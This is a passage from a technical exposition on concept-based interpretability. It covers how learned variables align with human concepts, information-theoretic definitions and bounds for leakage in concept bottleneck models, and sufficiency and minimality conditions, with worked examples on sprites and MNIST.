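Both variables carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits about size and nothing about any other factor. Someone turning the size knob would see the shuffled variable change and correctly conclude that it is related to size. But they would probably assume that a reading of 8 means a large sprite, when it means the third smallest, and they could not predict how the reading would change with the next turn of the knob.

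Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree, distinguishes the two codes. It equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. The identity code scores 1. The shuffled code's squared differences add up to 76, so it scores 1 − 456/504 ≈ 0.10. All 40,320 one-to-one codes from eight sizes to eight readings carry 3 bits, but only two are monotonic. A measure of alignment therefore needs a term for simplicity as well as one for information.

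### Measuring simplicity

In the GlanceNets work, Marconato and colleagues tried to measure both conditions at once with a linear version of DCI. They fit a linear regression that predicts every factor from the learned variables, with a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights to zero. Let b_ji be the weight of variable j in the prediction of factor i. The share of variable j's weight that goes to factor i is

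p_ji = |b_ji| / Σ_k |b_jk|,

and the variable's dispersion is −Σ_i p_ji log₂ p_ji. It is zero if the variable helps to predict only one factor. The earlier soft variable for "is a heart" gets weights for shape and position in the ratio 7 to 1. Its dispersion is 0.54 bits.

The argument for this measure is that an accurate linear fit without dispersion implies both D1 and D2. This holds when there are as many variables as factors, but can fail when there are more. For M = (G₁, G₂, G₁ XOR G₂), the regression predicts both factors perfectly from the first two variables and gives the XOR variable no weight, so the measure doesn't detect that this variable mixes the factors.

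Linear DCI also misses some codes that are aligned, as Marconato and colleagues acknowledge, because a monotonic relation need not be a straight line. Their later proposal is to measure the two conditions separately. For D1 they suggest the interventional robustness score or a similar measure, which also shows which variable belongs to which factor. For D2 they suggest taking many pairs of values g and g′ of one factor, holding the other factors fixed, and computing the rank correlation between

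|g − g′|² and ‖E[M_J | do(G_i ← g)] − E[M_J | do(G_i ← g′)]‖².

This asks whether larger changes in the factor produce larger changes in the representation. The next table compares the measures on the two codes above and on a third, which doubles at every step (1, 2, 4, …, 128):

| Code for size | Information | Monotonic? | Rank correlation of values | Variance in size explained by a linear fit | Rank correlation of distances |
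|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 3 bits | Yes | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Doubling | 3 bits | Yes | 1 | 72% | 0.62 |
| Shuffled | 3 bits | No | 0.10 | 1% | −0.33 |

The doubling code satisfies D2 perfectly, but both proposed measures penalize it. The rank correlation of distances penalizes it because the reading changes by 64 between sizes 7 and 8, more than it changes between sizes 1 and 7. In effect, this measure tests for even spacing. The ordinary rank correlation of values fits D2 better, but it applies only to a single variable and a factor with a natural order.

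Dispersion alone is not enough to judge alignment, as the shuffled code shows. The regression gives this code little weight, all of it on size, so its dispersion is zero and only the poor fit reveals the problem. Marconato and colleagues reported the quality of fit alongside the alignment score in their GlanceNets experiments. They compared ordinary concept bottleneck models with GlanceNets, which are VAEs trained with concept labels and a classifier that uses only the interpretable variables. The datasets were dSprites, MPI3D and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with concept labels for between 1% and 100% of the training images. GlanceNets had the better alignment score in 13 of 15 comparisons and similar accuracy in 14. Since the score favours linear codes, some of that advantage may come from greater linearity rather than less mixing.

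Measuring by intervention also has practical drawbacks. It requires changing one factor at a time, which is easy with generated sprites but hard with photographs of birds. The number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of concepts.

### Blocks of variables

Sometimes several variables together represent something a person understands. A model might encode a sprite's position as its distance and angle from the centre instead of x and y. Moving the sprite from (3, 4) to (4, 4) changes the distance from 5 to 5.7 and the angle from 53° to 45°. Each variable depends on both x and y, so the representation fails D1. However, the pair still describes position and nothing else.

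Block alignment handles such cases by transferring names to groups of variables. Marconato and colleagues divide both the factors and the variables into non-overlapping blocks. D1 then requires each block of variables to depend on only one block of factors. For position, the information-theoretic form of this condition is I(distance, angle; other factors | x, y) = 0. The condition allows factors to mix within a block but not across blocks.

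One-hot codes need blocks for a different reason. If a sprite can be a square, an ellipse or a heart, a model may represent its shape with three variables, setting one to 1 and the others to 0. Each variable depends only on shape, so D1 holds even without blocks. But the "is an ellipse" variable is not monotonic, since it takes the values 0, 1, 0 as the shape goes from square to ellipse to heart, and the order of the shapes is arbitrary. As a block, the three variables identify the shape exactly.

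D2 for blocks replaces monotonicity with two requirements on the average of the variables over the noise. The map from factors to averages must be invertible, so that the factors can be recovered, and it must be *simulatable*, meaning a person can work out in their head what it will do. Simulatability, unlike invertibility, depends on the person. According to Marconato and colleagues, a rotated or shifted coordinate system passes. A block that combined the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky would probably fail, because the two are unrelated and a user would struggle to see how the model had combined them.

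The measures are hard to apply to alignment. Rotating x and y by 45° is harmless, yet linear DCI assigns each rotated variable 1 bit of dispersion, the maximum for two factors. Marconato and colleagues state that no existing metric suits the block-wise case.

### Concepts that cause one another

Factors can also affect each other, as when heating metal changes its colour. Marconato and colleagues consider a model whose three variables are the metal's temperature in Celsius, its temperature in Fahrenheit, and its colour. Heating the metal changes all three, while painting it changes only the colour variable. If someone heats the metal while holding its colour fixed, the colour variable does not change.

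The colour variable therefore remains aligned even though temperature affects the metal's colour. It shares information with temperature only through the actual colour, so I(colour variable; temperature | colour) = 0. A user would want the variable to change when heat changes the metal's colour, since otherwise it would not represent colour correctly.

Changing a variable inside a model can give a different result from changing the same property in the world. Suppose a model has one variable for a metal's temperature and another for its colour, and they read "20°C, grey". Heating the real metal to 900°C makes them read "900°C, red". Setting the temperature variable to 900°C inside the model gives "900°C, grey" if the model has no link from temperature to colour. An ordinary concept bottleneck model has no such link. It predicts each concept from the input, so correcting one does not change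 the others.

The example fails to satisfy **causal abstraction**, which requires that intervening in one causal model and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the other model. The person's causal model has an arrow from temperature to colour and the machine's has none, so the results are "900°C, red" and "900°C, grey". The variables are still aligned with the person's concepts, which guarantees that a user can read them. A user who also wants to reason about what would happen if a variable changed needs causal abstraction as well.

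Researchers more often use causal abstraction to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. *Causal Abstraction*, a 2023 theoretical paper, illustrates this with a hand-built network whose weights give no indication of the algorithm it implements. The network and the algorithm nevertheless behave identically under matching interventions. In the constructive version, which *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also adopts, each high-level variable has its own block of low-level variables and a function that translates the block's values into values of the high-level variable. Researchers also call this pairing of blocks and functions an "alignment", but a person need not be able to follow the functions.

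As with the shuffled code, a perfect match means little unless we limit how complex the translation can be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. They confirmed this with language models on a task where the model completes a sentence with the right person's name. They replaced part of a network's internal state with the state from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. With flexible enough translations, it did so 100% of the time, even in networks with random, untrained weights. Linear translations do not have this problem, but some concepts appear to have non-linear codes, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to trade a translation's complexity against its accuracy.

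### Whose concepts, and how simple

The definition so far compares the model's variables with factors in the world. In 2022, Marconato and colleagues justified this by assuming that people understand some of these factors, such as the colour of a sprite, and that these can stand in for the user's concepts. A year later they argued that the variables should instead be compared with H, the vocabulary of the particular person who reads the explanation. Most people know nothing about the biological processes that make an apple look ripe, but they can see that it is red. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which would only confuse a patient.

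A representation can be aligned with one person's concepts but not with another's. Suppose an object is equally likely to be red, green, blue or yellow, and the model's colour variable distinguishes all four, so it carries 2 bits. For a colour-blind person who sees red and green as the same colour, the concept of colour has only 1.5 bits. The remaining half bit distinguishes red from green. This person has no name for that distinction, so when the variable moves between its values for red and green, the change will look like noise to them.

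The mathematics also becomes less secure, because H does not cause M in the causal diagram of Marconato and colleagues. The person and the model both receive the same input, so setting H directly would change the person's perception but not the model. Changing H therefore has to mean changing the world so that the person perceives something different, and there may be many such changes with different effects on the model. Marconato and colleagues average over them, so the result depends on how common each one is.

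Barbiero and colleagues also define interpretability relative to a user, but they compare the model's reasoning with the person's, not only their variables. Given a translation τ, a model m is interpretable to a person with reasoning h if τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x. The person's conclusion from the translated input must match the model's translated output. Aligned variables do not guarantee this, because the model's head could combine them in a way the person would not expect.

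Marconato and colleagues say that alignment is not sufficient for understanding, since a user can misread an explanation through inattention or because it contains too much at once. They also don't think perfect alignment is necessary. People communicate well without agreeing exactly on what words mean, so approximate alignment may be enough, and the tolerable error depends on the application. Only the concepts and values that appear in explanations need to be aligned. For example, a model that judges whether apples are ripe needs a clear meaning for "red" but perhaps not for "blue". This makes the condition easier to meet, but the guarantee then covers only the kinds of input that someone has checked.

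They leave open who decides what counts as simple, though they suggest user studies and allow each application to tighten D2. Their own examples show how hard it is to draw the line in advance. They accept distance and angle as a description of position, and give a conformal map (one that preserves the angles between lines at every point) as an example that may be too hard to follow. Yet replacing the distance with its logarithm turns the description they accept into a conformal map. A patient user could also learn the shuffled code, since its table has only eight entries. Monotonicity is a reasonable default for a single ordered concept, but the mathematics doesn't establish it as the limit of what a person can understand.

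Some researchers test people directly. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports a user test in which people looked at images that shared a learned concept and had to either find an image that did not belong or choose one that completed the set. People were up to 25% more accurate on the first task and up to 64% more accurate on the second with the proposed model's concepts than with those of a rival model, BotCL. Such tests show that people can recognise a concept from its clearest examples, but they would not reveal that a "black wings" variable also rises slightly when the bird is on water.

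### Faithfulness and other meanings of alignment

A post-hoc explainer can use concepts that a person understands perfectly and still misdescribe the network. Marconato and colleagues distinguish alignment, which concerns the map from the person's concepts H to the extracted concepts Ĥ, from faithfulness, which concerns the map from the network's representation M to Ĥ. If an explainer detects stripes exactly as a person would, but the network doesn't use stripes to classify, the explainer's concept is aligned but unfaithful. A list of every neuron's activation would be faithful, but hardly anyone could understand it.

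An invertible map from M to Ĥ is a good basis for faithfulness because it loses no information. Learning one can require many labelled examples if the network's own variables are not aligned with the concepts. For ℓ independent yes-or-no concepts, Marconato and colleagues put the number at up to 2^ℓ. If M is already aligned, roughly ℓ examples are enough, because one intervention per concept identifies its variable. For ten concepts, that is up to 1,024 examples compared with about ten. A concept bottleneck model has little need for such a map, because its head uses only the learned concepts.

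"Alignment" has two further meanings in work on representations. In contrastive learning, which trains a model to recognise inputs that belong together, the word means that paired inputs, such as a photograph and its caption, get similar representations. Rotating the whole representation leaves the distance between every pair unchanged but can mix all the concepts. A representation can therefore align pairs well and still fail D1 completely.

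The other meaning is similarity between two networks. Common measures such as canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) compare representations as wholes. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, object that these do not show which concepts the networks share. They work with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, and treat each feature as a concept. They then distinguish two properties:

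- *Translation* holds if one network's concepts can be decoded into the other network's representation of the same input.
- *Concept consistency* holds if both networks assign the same concept values to the same input.

In theory, the two properties are equivalent when the autoencoders reconstruct perfectly and no two sets of concept values decode to the same representation. In experiments, however, training for one did not reliably produce the other. Each property also has a weaker version for data without paired inputs, which compares only the overall distributions. On real data, matching the distributions did not match the individual inputs. This can happen because two variables can have the same distribution and still disagree every time, as a fair random bit and its opposite do. Adding pairs for as little as 1% of the data was enough to recover the match between individual inputs.

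Dhimoila and colleagues also checked their alignment score against human judgement. Participants saw the images that most strongly activated a concept in one network, then chose which of two sets of images came from the corresponding concept in another. For concepts with a high alignment score, the odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times those for well-extracted concepts with a low score, and 2.75 times those for concepts trained without an alignment term. People can therefore see the agreement that the score measures. But two networks can agree on a concept that the viewer has no name for, and name transfer would then fail for both.

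## Leakage as information about excluded factors

An aligned variable depends only on its own factor, so an aligned representation cannot leak. Researchers found leakage in trained models before anyone had defined it, and the definition came from their tests.

### How researchers found it

In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues attributed the extra information in their one-concept x-ray models to joint training. They judged that models trained sequentially or independently predicted arthritis only about as well as the true concept did. However, their figures suggest that some leakage remained. The sequential model's error was 0.02 to 0.09 lower than the true concept's for nine of the ten concepts, and equal for the tenth.

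Mahinpei and colleagues showed in the same year that leakage does not require joint training. They chose two concepts for the MNIST handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images. The true label for both concepts was then always "no", so a predictor given only the true labels could do no better than 50% at telling odd digits from even ones. They trained the concept encoder without parity labels, froze it, and trained a second network to predict parity from the two concept probabilities. The second network was right 69% of the time. With odd and even digits equally common, that accuracy requires the two probabilities to contain at least 0.11 bits of information about parity.

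This happened because the images' first principal component, the direction along which they varied most, predicted parity with 86% accuracy by itself and correlated with both the "is a 4" variable (−0.72) and the "is a 5" variable (−0.67). All the images were far from being a 4, but some were further than others, and that distance was related to parity.

Two other remedies also failed. In one experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, models had to predict whether at least two of three independent random numbers were positive, with the signs of the numbers as the concepts. Knowing only two signs allows at most 75% accuracy, but joint models trained with two concepts exceeded 90%. Each of the two learned variables could also predict the missing sign, with an AUC of about 0.75. (AUC is the probability that a variable ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) Adding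 a spare variable for the missing concept only reduced this to about 0.69. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried concept whitening, which removes correlations between the learned variables, but uncorrelated variables can still share information, and each concept could still be predicted from variables meant for the others.

In their 2022 GlanceNets work, Marconato and colleagues tested whether concepts could reveal a factor that had barely varied during training. They trained models on dSprites images in which the sprite's shape, size and rotation varied but its position stayed close to the centre, with full annotations for the three varying factors. In the test images, its position also varied, and the task was to predict from the concept variables whether the sprite lay within a fixed distance of one corner. They scored leakage as 2·|accuracy − ½|, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect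 predictions.

The ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 80%, which corresponds to 90% accuracy. A GlanceNet without its rejection step scored 98%, or 99% accuracy. If the two labels were equally common, the models' variables held at least 0.53 and 0.92 bits, respectively, about a 1-bit label, although nobody had trained them to represent position.

The complete GlanceNet had almost no leakage because it rejects inputs that look different from its training data and gives them a random label. In a version of the MNIST test where models were trained on 4s and 5s and tested on the other digits, rejection reduced the score from about 30% to 2%, while the ordinary model scored 28%. GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the test images. Rejection stops a model from acting on leaked information, but the variables still contain it, as the 98% score without this step shows.

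### A definition in bits

Marconato and colleagues turned tests of this kind into a definition in 2023. They divide the factors into G_I, which the interpretable variables M_J should carry, and G_-I, which M_J should exclude. They then choose a label Y that depends only on G_-I. If M_J carries only G_I, it will be useless for predicting Y.

This reasoning fails if the two groups of factors are correlated. Suppose that sprites are equally often hearts and squares, and that three quarters of the hearts but only one quarter of the squares are at the top right. A perfect variable for shape then has 0.189 bits of information about position without leaking anything. The definition therefore sets G_-I by intervention, which cuts its link to the common cause U. The factors now have the distribution

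p′(g) = p(g_I) · w(g_-I),

where w is the experimenter's choice of how often to use each setting. Any w will do as long as Y varies. Leakage is then

Λ = max over q of E[log₂ q(Y|X)] − max over r of E[log₂ r(Y)].

The predictor r ignores the input. The predictor q may use M_J, and if the encoder is noisy, q averages its predictions over the values that the encoder could produce for the image:

q(y|x) = E over m ~ p(m_J|x) of [q(y|m)].

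The best r gives each label its overall frequency, which makes the second term −H(Y). Λ is therefore the number of bits by which the best predictor with access to M_J improves on guessing from those frequencies. Λ depends on both Y and w, so comparing models is fair only if the label and the interventions are the same.

### The bounds on Λ

Marconato and colleagues prove that

I(M_J;Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(G_-I;Y),

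with all quantities computed under the intervention. Both halves use Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms.

For the lower bound:

1. By Jensen's inequality, log₂ q(y|x) is at least the average of log₂ q(y|m) over the encoder's possible outputs for x.
2. Averaging over the data gives E[log₂ q(Y|X)] ≥ E[log₂ q(Y|M_J)].
3. Choose q(y|m) to be the true conditional probability p(y|m). The right-hand side becomes −H(Y|M_J), and the best predictor must do at least as well.
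4. Subtracting the second term of Λ, which is −H(Y), gives Λ ≥ H(Y) − H(Y|M_J) = I(M_J;Y).

For the upper bound:

1. Hold the excluded factors at g_-I. The images still differ in other ways, but Y does not depend on those differences. Let q̄(y|g_-I) be the average prediction over these images.
2. By Jensen's inequality, the average of log₂ q(y|x) over the same images is at most log₂ q̄(y|g_-I).
3. q̄ is itself a way of predicting Y from G_-I, so its expected log probability is at most −H(Y|G_-I).
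4. Therefore Λ ≤ H(Y) − H(Y|G_-I) = I(G_-I;Y).

If the encoder always gives the same output for the same image, there is nothing to average over and Λ equals I(M_J;Y). With a noisy encoder, the two can differ. Let Y be a fair bit that is plainly visible in the image, let G_-I be that same bit, and let M equal Y with probability 0.75. One value of M gives 0.189 bits of information about Y, as with the earrings and the necklace, so the lower bound is 0.189 bits and the upper bound is 1 bit.

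To find Λ, consider a predictor that gives probability 1 to whichever label M indicates. The definition averages its predictions over the encoder's noise. For every image, three quarters of the possible outputs indicate the true label, so the averaged prediction gives that label a probability of 0.75, and no other predictor does better. The log loss is −log₂ 0.75 = 0.415 bits, and Λ = 1 − 0.415 = 0.585. Without the averaging, this predictor would perform very poorly, because a quarter of its predictions would be certain and wrong.

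In practice, GlanceNets pass the encoder's mean to the classifier. In this example the mean is 0.75 when Y is 1 and 0.25 when Y is 0, so it determines Y. The same encoder therefore leaks 0.189 bits if the next stage receives one sample, 0.585 bits if it averages its predictions over many samples, and 1 bit if it receives the mean. Anyone reporting a leakage figure for a noisy encoder needs to state which of these cases it describes.

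### Why separation prevents leakage

Content-style separation means that changing only the excluded factors leaves the interpretable variables unchanged. Formally, EMPIDA(G_I, M_J) = 0, where M_J now stands for all the interpretable variables together. Equivalently, p(m_J | g_I, g_-I) = p(m_J | g_I) for every combination of factor values. The variables may still mix the factors in G_I with one another.

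Separation makes Λ zero for every label that depends only on G_-I. It isn't enough to show that I(M_J;Y) is zero, because Λ can be larger. The proof goes back to the average prediction q̄ from the upper bound:

1. The intervention makes G_I independent of G_-I, and under separation M_J depends only on G_I and noise. M_J therefore has the same distribution for every setting of the excluded factors: p(m_J | g_-I) = p(m_J).
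2. The average prediction is q̄(y|g_-I) = Σ q(y|m) p(m|g_-I) = Σ q(y|m) p(m), with both sums over m. This is one fixed distribution over labels, whatever the setting.
3. No fixed distribution can beat the overall label frequencies, so Λ ≤ 0. The lower bound gives Λ ≥ 0, so Λ = 0.

Aligned representations satisfy separation, and therefore do not leak, because condition D1 ties each interpretable variable to one factor in G_I. The proof also relies on the noise in each variable being independent of the noise in the others. Suppose each image contains a speck that is black or white with equal probability. Let M₁ record the speck's colour, and let M₂ record the same colour but flip it when the sprite is at the top right. Each variable alone is equally likely to take either value whatever the factors are, so neither seems to depend on position. But comparing the two reveals whether the sprite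 is at the top right. Trained encoders could behave like this, since all their variables come from the same pixels.

Marconato and colleagues extend the result to leakage between concepts included in the model. If only one of the included factors helps predict the label, variables aligned with the other factors cannot predict it. The proof is the same but treats the informative factor as excluded for those variables.

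### Zero leakage does not prove separation

Marconato and colleagues also claim the converse, that Λ can be zero only if M_J has no information about G_-I. The argument appears in both the preprint and the journal version of their paper. It cites the data-processing inequality for

I(M_J;Y) ≥ I(M_J;G_-I),

and concludes that if the left-hand side is zero, so is the right. But in their own causal diagram the inequality runs the other way. The connection between the label and the variables is Y ← G_-I → X → M_J, so M_J and Y are independent once G_-I is known. The data-processing inequality then gives

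I(M_J;Y) ≤ I(M_J;G_-I).

Λ can be zero even when M_J contains information about the excluded factors. For example, let a sprite's horizontal and vertical positions be independent fair bits, both excluded from the concepts. Let Y be the horizontal position, and let M_J store the vertical position. Then M_J does not help predict Y, so Λ = 0, but it contains 1 bit of information about the excluded factors.

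The error does not affect the bounds or the proof that separation prevents leakage, because neither uses this step, but it does affect how to interpret experiments. Marconato and colleagues suggest using leakage as a proxy for failures of separation. A positive Λ proves that separation has failed, but a Λ of zero shows only that M_J does not help predict one particular label.

The MNIST parity test can miss leakage that doesn't help predict parity. Without the 4s and 5s, the digits are 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Two of the four smaller digits are even, and so are two of the four larger ones. A concept variable that perfectly separated the smaller digits from the larger ones would leak 1 bit about the digit, but a classifier using only that variable would still predict parity with 50% accuracy.

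One repair is to make the label the complete set of excluded factors, Y = G_-I. The lower bound then becomes Λ ≥ I(M_J;G_-I), so Λ = 0 implies that M_J contains no information about them. Testing every label that depends on G_-I achieves the same. Testing each excluded factor separately is not enough, because a variable that records whether the horizontal and vertical bits match has no information about either bit alone but 1 bit about the position. Separate yes-or-no labels for each of the four corners would detect this information.

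Even this does not quite establish separation, although Marconato and colleagues treat "no information about G_-I" and separation as the same condition. Let M_J be the XOR of shape and vertical position, two independent fair bits. M_J has no information about either bit alone, so Λ is zero for every label. But moving the sprite up or down always flips M_J, so separation fails and I(M_J;G_-I|G_I) = 1 bit.

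The stricter test gives both predictors the true values of G_I and asks how much M_J adds. This is how Almudévar and colleagues arrived at their percentages for MPI3D and Shapes3D, though without intervening on the factors. The simpler test is sufficient if the included factors can be recovered exactly from M_J. In that case, knowing G_I adds nothing to knowing M_J, and the chain rule gives

I(M_J;G_-I) = I(M_J,G_I;G_-I) = I(G_I;G_-I) + I(M_J;G_-I|G_I).

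The intervention makes I(G_I;G_-I) zero, so the two measures agree. Leakage in a concept model with perfect concept accuracy therefore cannot go undetected in this way, as long as the test uses all the model's variables together and covers every combination of factors.

### Competing explanations

Marconato and colleagues compare explanations of leakage using an example from Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. A model has to tell cats from dogs using two concepts, "tail" and "fur". Suppose all the animals have both, so the true concepts can't separate cats from dogs, but the learned variable for fur is 0.8 for cats and 0.9 for dogs. The variable then correctly indicates fur in every picture while also distinguishing every cat from every dog.

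Havasi and colleagues attribute such leakage to the use of a continuous variable for a yes-or-no concept, which leaves room for extra information. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, go further and call leakage "solely a symptom" of soft concepts. They demonstrated it with points in a plane, drawn from four clusters:

| Cluster centre | Concept | Label |
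|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 |

The concept depends on whether a point is in the upper or lower half, which by itself does not help predict the label. But within each half, one cluster is further from the dividing line than the other. A soft concept value rises with height, so it distinguishes all four clusters. Lockhart and colleagues predicted the label from the nearest examples, with 85.6% accuracy using soft values and 49.5% using values rounded to 0 or 1. On the MNIST parity task, accuracy was 67.3% and 50.5% respectively. They did not train a second network to predict the label, so the gap does not depend on how well such a network trained.

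Some researchers build this explanation into the definition of leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as I(Y;Ĉ|C), where Ĉ is the soft concept value and C is the hard one. By this measure, a model that uses only hard concepts cannot leak.

By the measure Λ, a binary variable can leak. Suppose that a binary fur variable misses the fur on 10% of cats but never on a dog. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, its concept accuracy is 95%, and it carries 0.05 bits about the species. A continuous variable need not leak. If the fur variable varied at random between 0.8 and 0.9 in the same way for both species, it would carry no information about the species. Continuity matters because it allows more leakage. In this example, a binary variable with 95% concept accuracy can leak at most 0.05 bits, while a continuous variable can leak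 a full bit with no concept errors.

Evidence from trained hard models is mixed. Mahinpei and colleagues split MNIST images with random planes through the space of pixel values and used the side of each plane an image fell on as a concept. With 100 such concepts, the hard values predicted parity with 78% accuracy and the soft ones with 92%. They concluded that hard concepts also encode more than intended, and *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) likewise warns that hard models can leak through irrelevant concepts. But the side an image falls on is a real property of the image and may itself be related to parity, so only the difference between 78% and 92% clearly comes from the soft values.

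In 2026, Park used a different test, shuffling the concept labels to make the concepts meaningless. The accuracy of a model that depends on what its concepts mean should then fall to chance, which is 10% on the CIFAR-10 image collection and 1% on CIFAR-100. Hard models and Park's own model fell to chance or close to it. The model LF-CBM stayed almost as accurate as before, and replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones sharply reduced its accuracy. However, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), combining hard concepts with independent training, as Margeloiu and colleagues recommend, lowers performance.

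Lockhart and colleagues tried to preserve one useful feature of soft values, that they show when the model is unsure. They ran the encoder many times with random neurons switched off, rounded each answer to 0 or 1, and averaged the results. On the four clusters above, this left accuracy at chance, as intended. In another dataset, the two clusters with label 0 overlapped completely but had different concept values, so nobody could tell the concept for those points. Accuracy there rose from 51.9% with ordinary hard concepts to 95.2%, because uncertainty about the concept was a sign of label 0. Lockhart and colleagues count this as a legitimate use of uncertainty. Under the definition of Λ, it is leakage if whatever makes the concept ambiguous is an excluded factor. The two views differ on whether uncertainty about a concept belongs to that concept.

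In their GlanceNets work, Marconato and colleagues proposed another explanation, that models leak when given inputs unlike their training data. If every training sprite is at the centre, nothing in training discourages the shape variable from responding to position. Measuring leakage on the training data would not reveal this response, since position has no entropy there. This explanation fits the dSprites test well. It does not explain the original MNIST result, in which the training and test images both lacked 4s and 5s, or the four clusters, where the training and test sets came from the same distribution. It also does not explain the fur example if the training pictures included both cats and dogs.

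By 2023, Marconato and colleagues had concluded that both kinds of leakage come from a lack of content-style separation. Suppose some excluded factor, such as the shape of the muzzle, distinguishes cats from dogs. If the fur variable satisfied separation, it would not change with the muzzle, so it could not identify the species. This account covers all the cases, but partly because it comes close to restating what leakage is. It identifies a property that rules out leakage but does not explain why training so often fails to produce it. The other two explanations do this better, because they point out that soft values depend on an input's distance from a decision boundary and that nothing in training makes a model ignore a factor that never varied.

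### Which condition implies which

The table uses sprites with four independent factors: shape and size, which are included, and horizontal and vertical position, which are excluded. The table assumes that each variable has its own independent noise and that the interventions cover every combination of factors. "No leakage" means that Λ = 0 for every label that depends only on position.

| If this holds | does this follow? | | Reason or counterexample |
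|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Disentanglement | Yes | D1 forbids mixing. |
| Disentanglement | Alignment | No | A shuffled code for size depends on one factor but is not monotonic. |
| Alignment | Separation | Yes | Every variable depends on one included factor. |
| Separation | Alignment or disentanglement | No | A variable for shape XOR size ignores position but mixes two factors. |
| Disentanglement | Separation or no leakage | No | A variable named "shape" depends only on vertical position. |
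| Separation | No leakage | Yes | M_J has the same distribution at every position. |
| No leakage | Separation or disentanglement | No | Shape XOR vertical position predicts no position label but changes whenever the sprite moves up or down. |
| No leakage | Alignment | No | A constant variable leaks nothing and represents nothing. |
| Λ = 0 for one label | No leakage | No | The label is horizontal position and M_J stores vertical position. |

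## Dividing a variable's information into intended, mixed and irrelevant parts

The tests so far each look for a particular kind of unwanted information. Λ, for instance, depends on a label that somebody has to choose. The chain rule allows a full account of a single variable, because it divides all the information that M_j has about the input into three parts:

I(M_j;X) = I(M_j;G_i) + I(M_j;G_-i|G_i) + I(M_j;X|G).

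- The *intended* part, I(M_j;G_i), is information about the factor that the variable should carry.
- The *mixed* part, I(M_j;G_-i|G_i), is what the variable adds about the other factors for someone who already knows G_i.
- The *irrelevant* part, I(M_j;X|G), concerns details of the input that no factor on the list describes, such as camera noise.

The three-part split follows from applying the chain rule to I(M_j;X,G) in two orders. Taking X first gives I(M_j;X) + I(M_j;G|X). If M_j depends on G only through X, as in the causal diagram of Marconato and colleagues, the last term is zero. Taking G first gives I(M_j;G) + I(M_j;X|G), and splitting I(M_j;G) once more produces the three parts. The assumption holds for any encoder that receives only the input, but would fail if the encoder also received, say, a caption that mentions the factors. Random noise that the encoder adds belongs to none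 of the parts because it has no information about X.

Suppose a sprite's shape S and position P are independent fair bits, and each picture also contains a speck N that is black or white with equal probability. The list of factors includes S and P but not N. The table gives the size of each part, in bits, for six versions of a variable that should carry the shape.

| Code | Total | Intended | Mixed | Irrelevant |
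|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 − S | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (S, P) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S XOR P | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (S, N) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

S and 1 − S get the same row because recoding a variable one-to-one leaves mutual information unchanged. A perfect row therefore shows that the variable contains the shape and nothing else, but a person could still misread it.

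The mixed part is 1 bit for both (S, P) and S XOR P, but only (S, P) reveals the position by itself, because the XOR code's bit is synergistic. The border between mixed and irrelevant depends on the list of factors. Adding the speck to the list moves the extra bit in (S, N) from irrelevant to mixed, although the variable is the same.

### Sufficiency and minimality

Suppose for now that the annotations are correct, so that C_j = G_i. Two conditions then describe an ideal variable:

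- **Sufficiency**: I(C_j;X|M_j) = 0. For someone who knows M_j, the picture has nothing to add about the concept. Equivalently, I(M_j;C_j) = I(X;C_j).
- **Minimality**: I(M_j;X|C_j) = 0. For someone who knows the concept, M_j has nothing to add about the picture. Equivalently, I(M_j;X) = I(M_j;C_j).

In the table, S and 1 − S are both sufficient for shape and minimal. The pairs (S, P) and (S, N) are sufficient but not minimal, and the constant is minimal but not sufficient.

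Subtracting the intended part from the total gives

I(M_j;X|C_j) = I(M_j;G_-i|G_i) + I(M_j;X|G).

Both terms on the right are nonnegative, so minimality removes the mixed and irrelevant parts together. Its main practical advantage is that nobody has to list or annotate the other factors.

*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) uses these conditions to define disentanglement for factors that depend on one another. For example, most bananas are yellow, so a variable for a fruit's shape also contains information about its colour. The conditions allow this as long as the variable gives no further information about colour once the shape is known.

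They start from four properties. First, given G_i, a variable for G_i should have no further information about the other factors. Second, it should have none about nuisances, meaning anything in the input outside the list of factors. Third, the rest of the representation should add nothing about G_i beyond what the variable provides. Fourth, the representation as a whole should contain everything the input reveals about G_i. They prove that sufficiency is equivalent to the last two properties and that minimality implies the first two.

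They go on to treat minimality and sufficiency as equivalent to all four, which is too strong. Take the code (S, P XOR N). Given the shape, it has no information about the position alone or about the speck alone, so it satisfies every property. But it contains 1 bit about the two jointly and is therefore not minimal. Almudévar and Ortega mention such joint effects themselves, as a reason to measure minimality directly. (They also print I(M_j;X) = I(G_i;X) as another form of sufficiency. This must be a slip, since a variable that records only the speck would satisfy it for shape.)

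Their scores turn the conditions into fractions:

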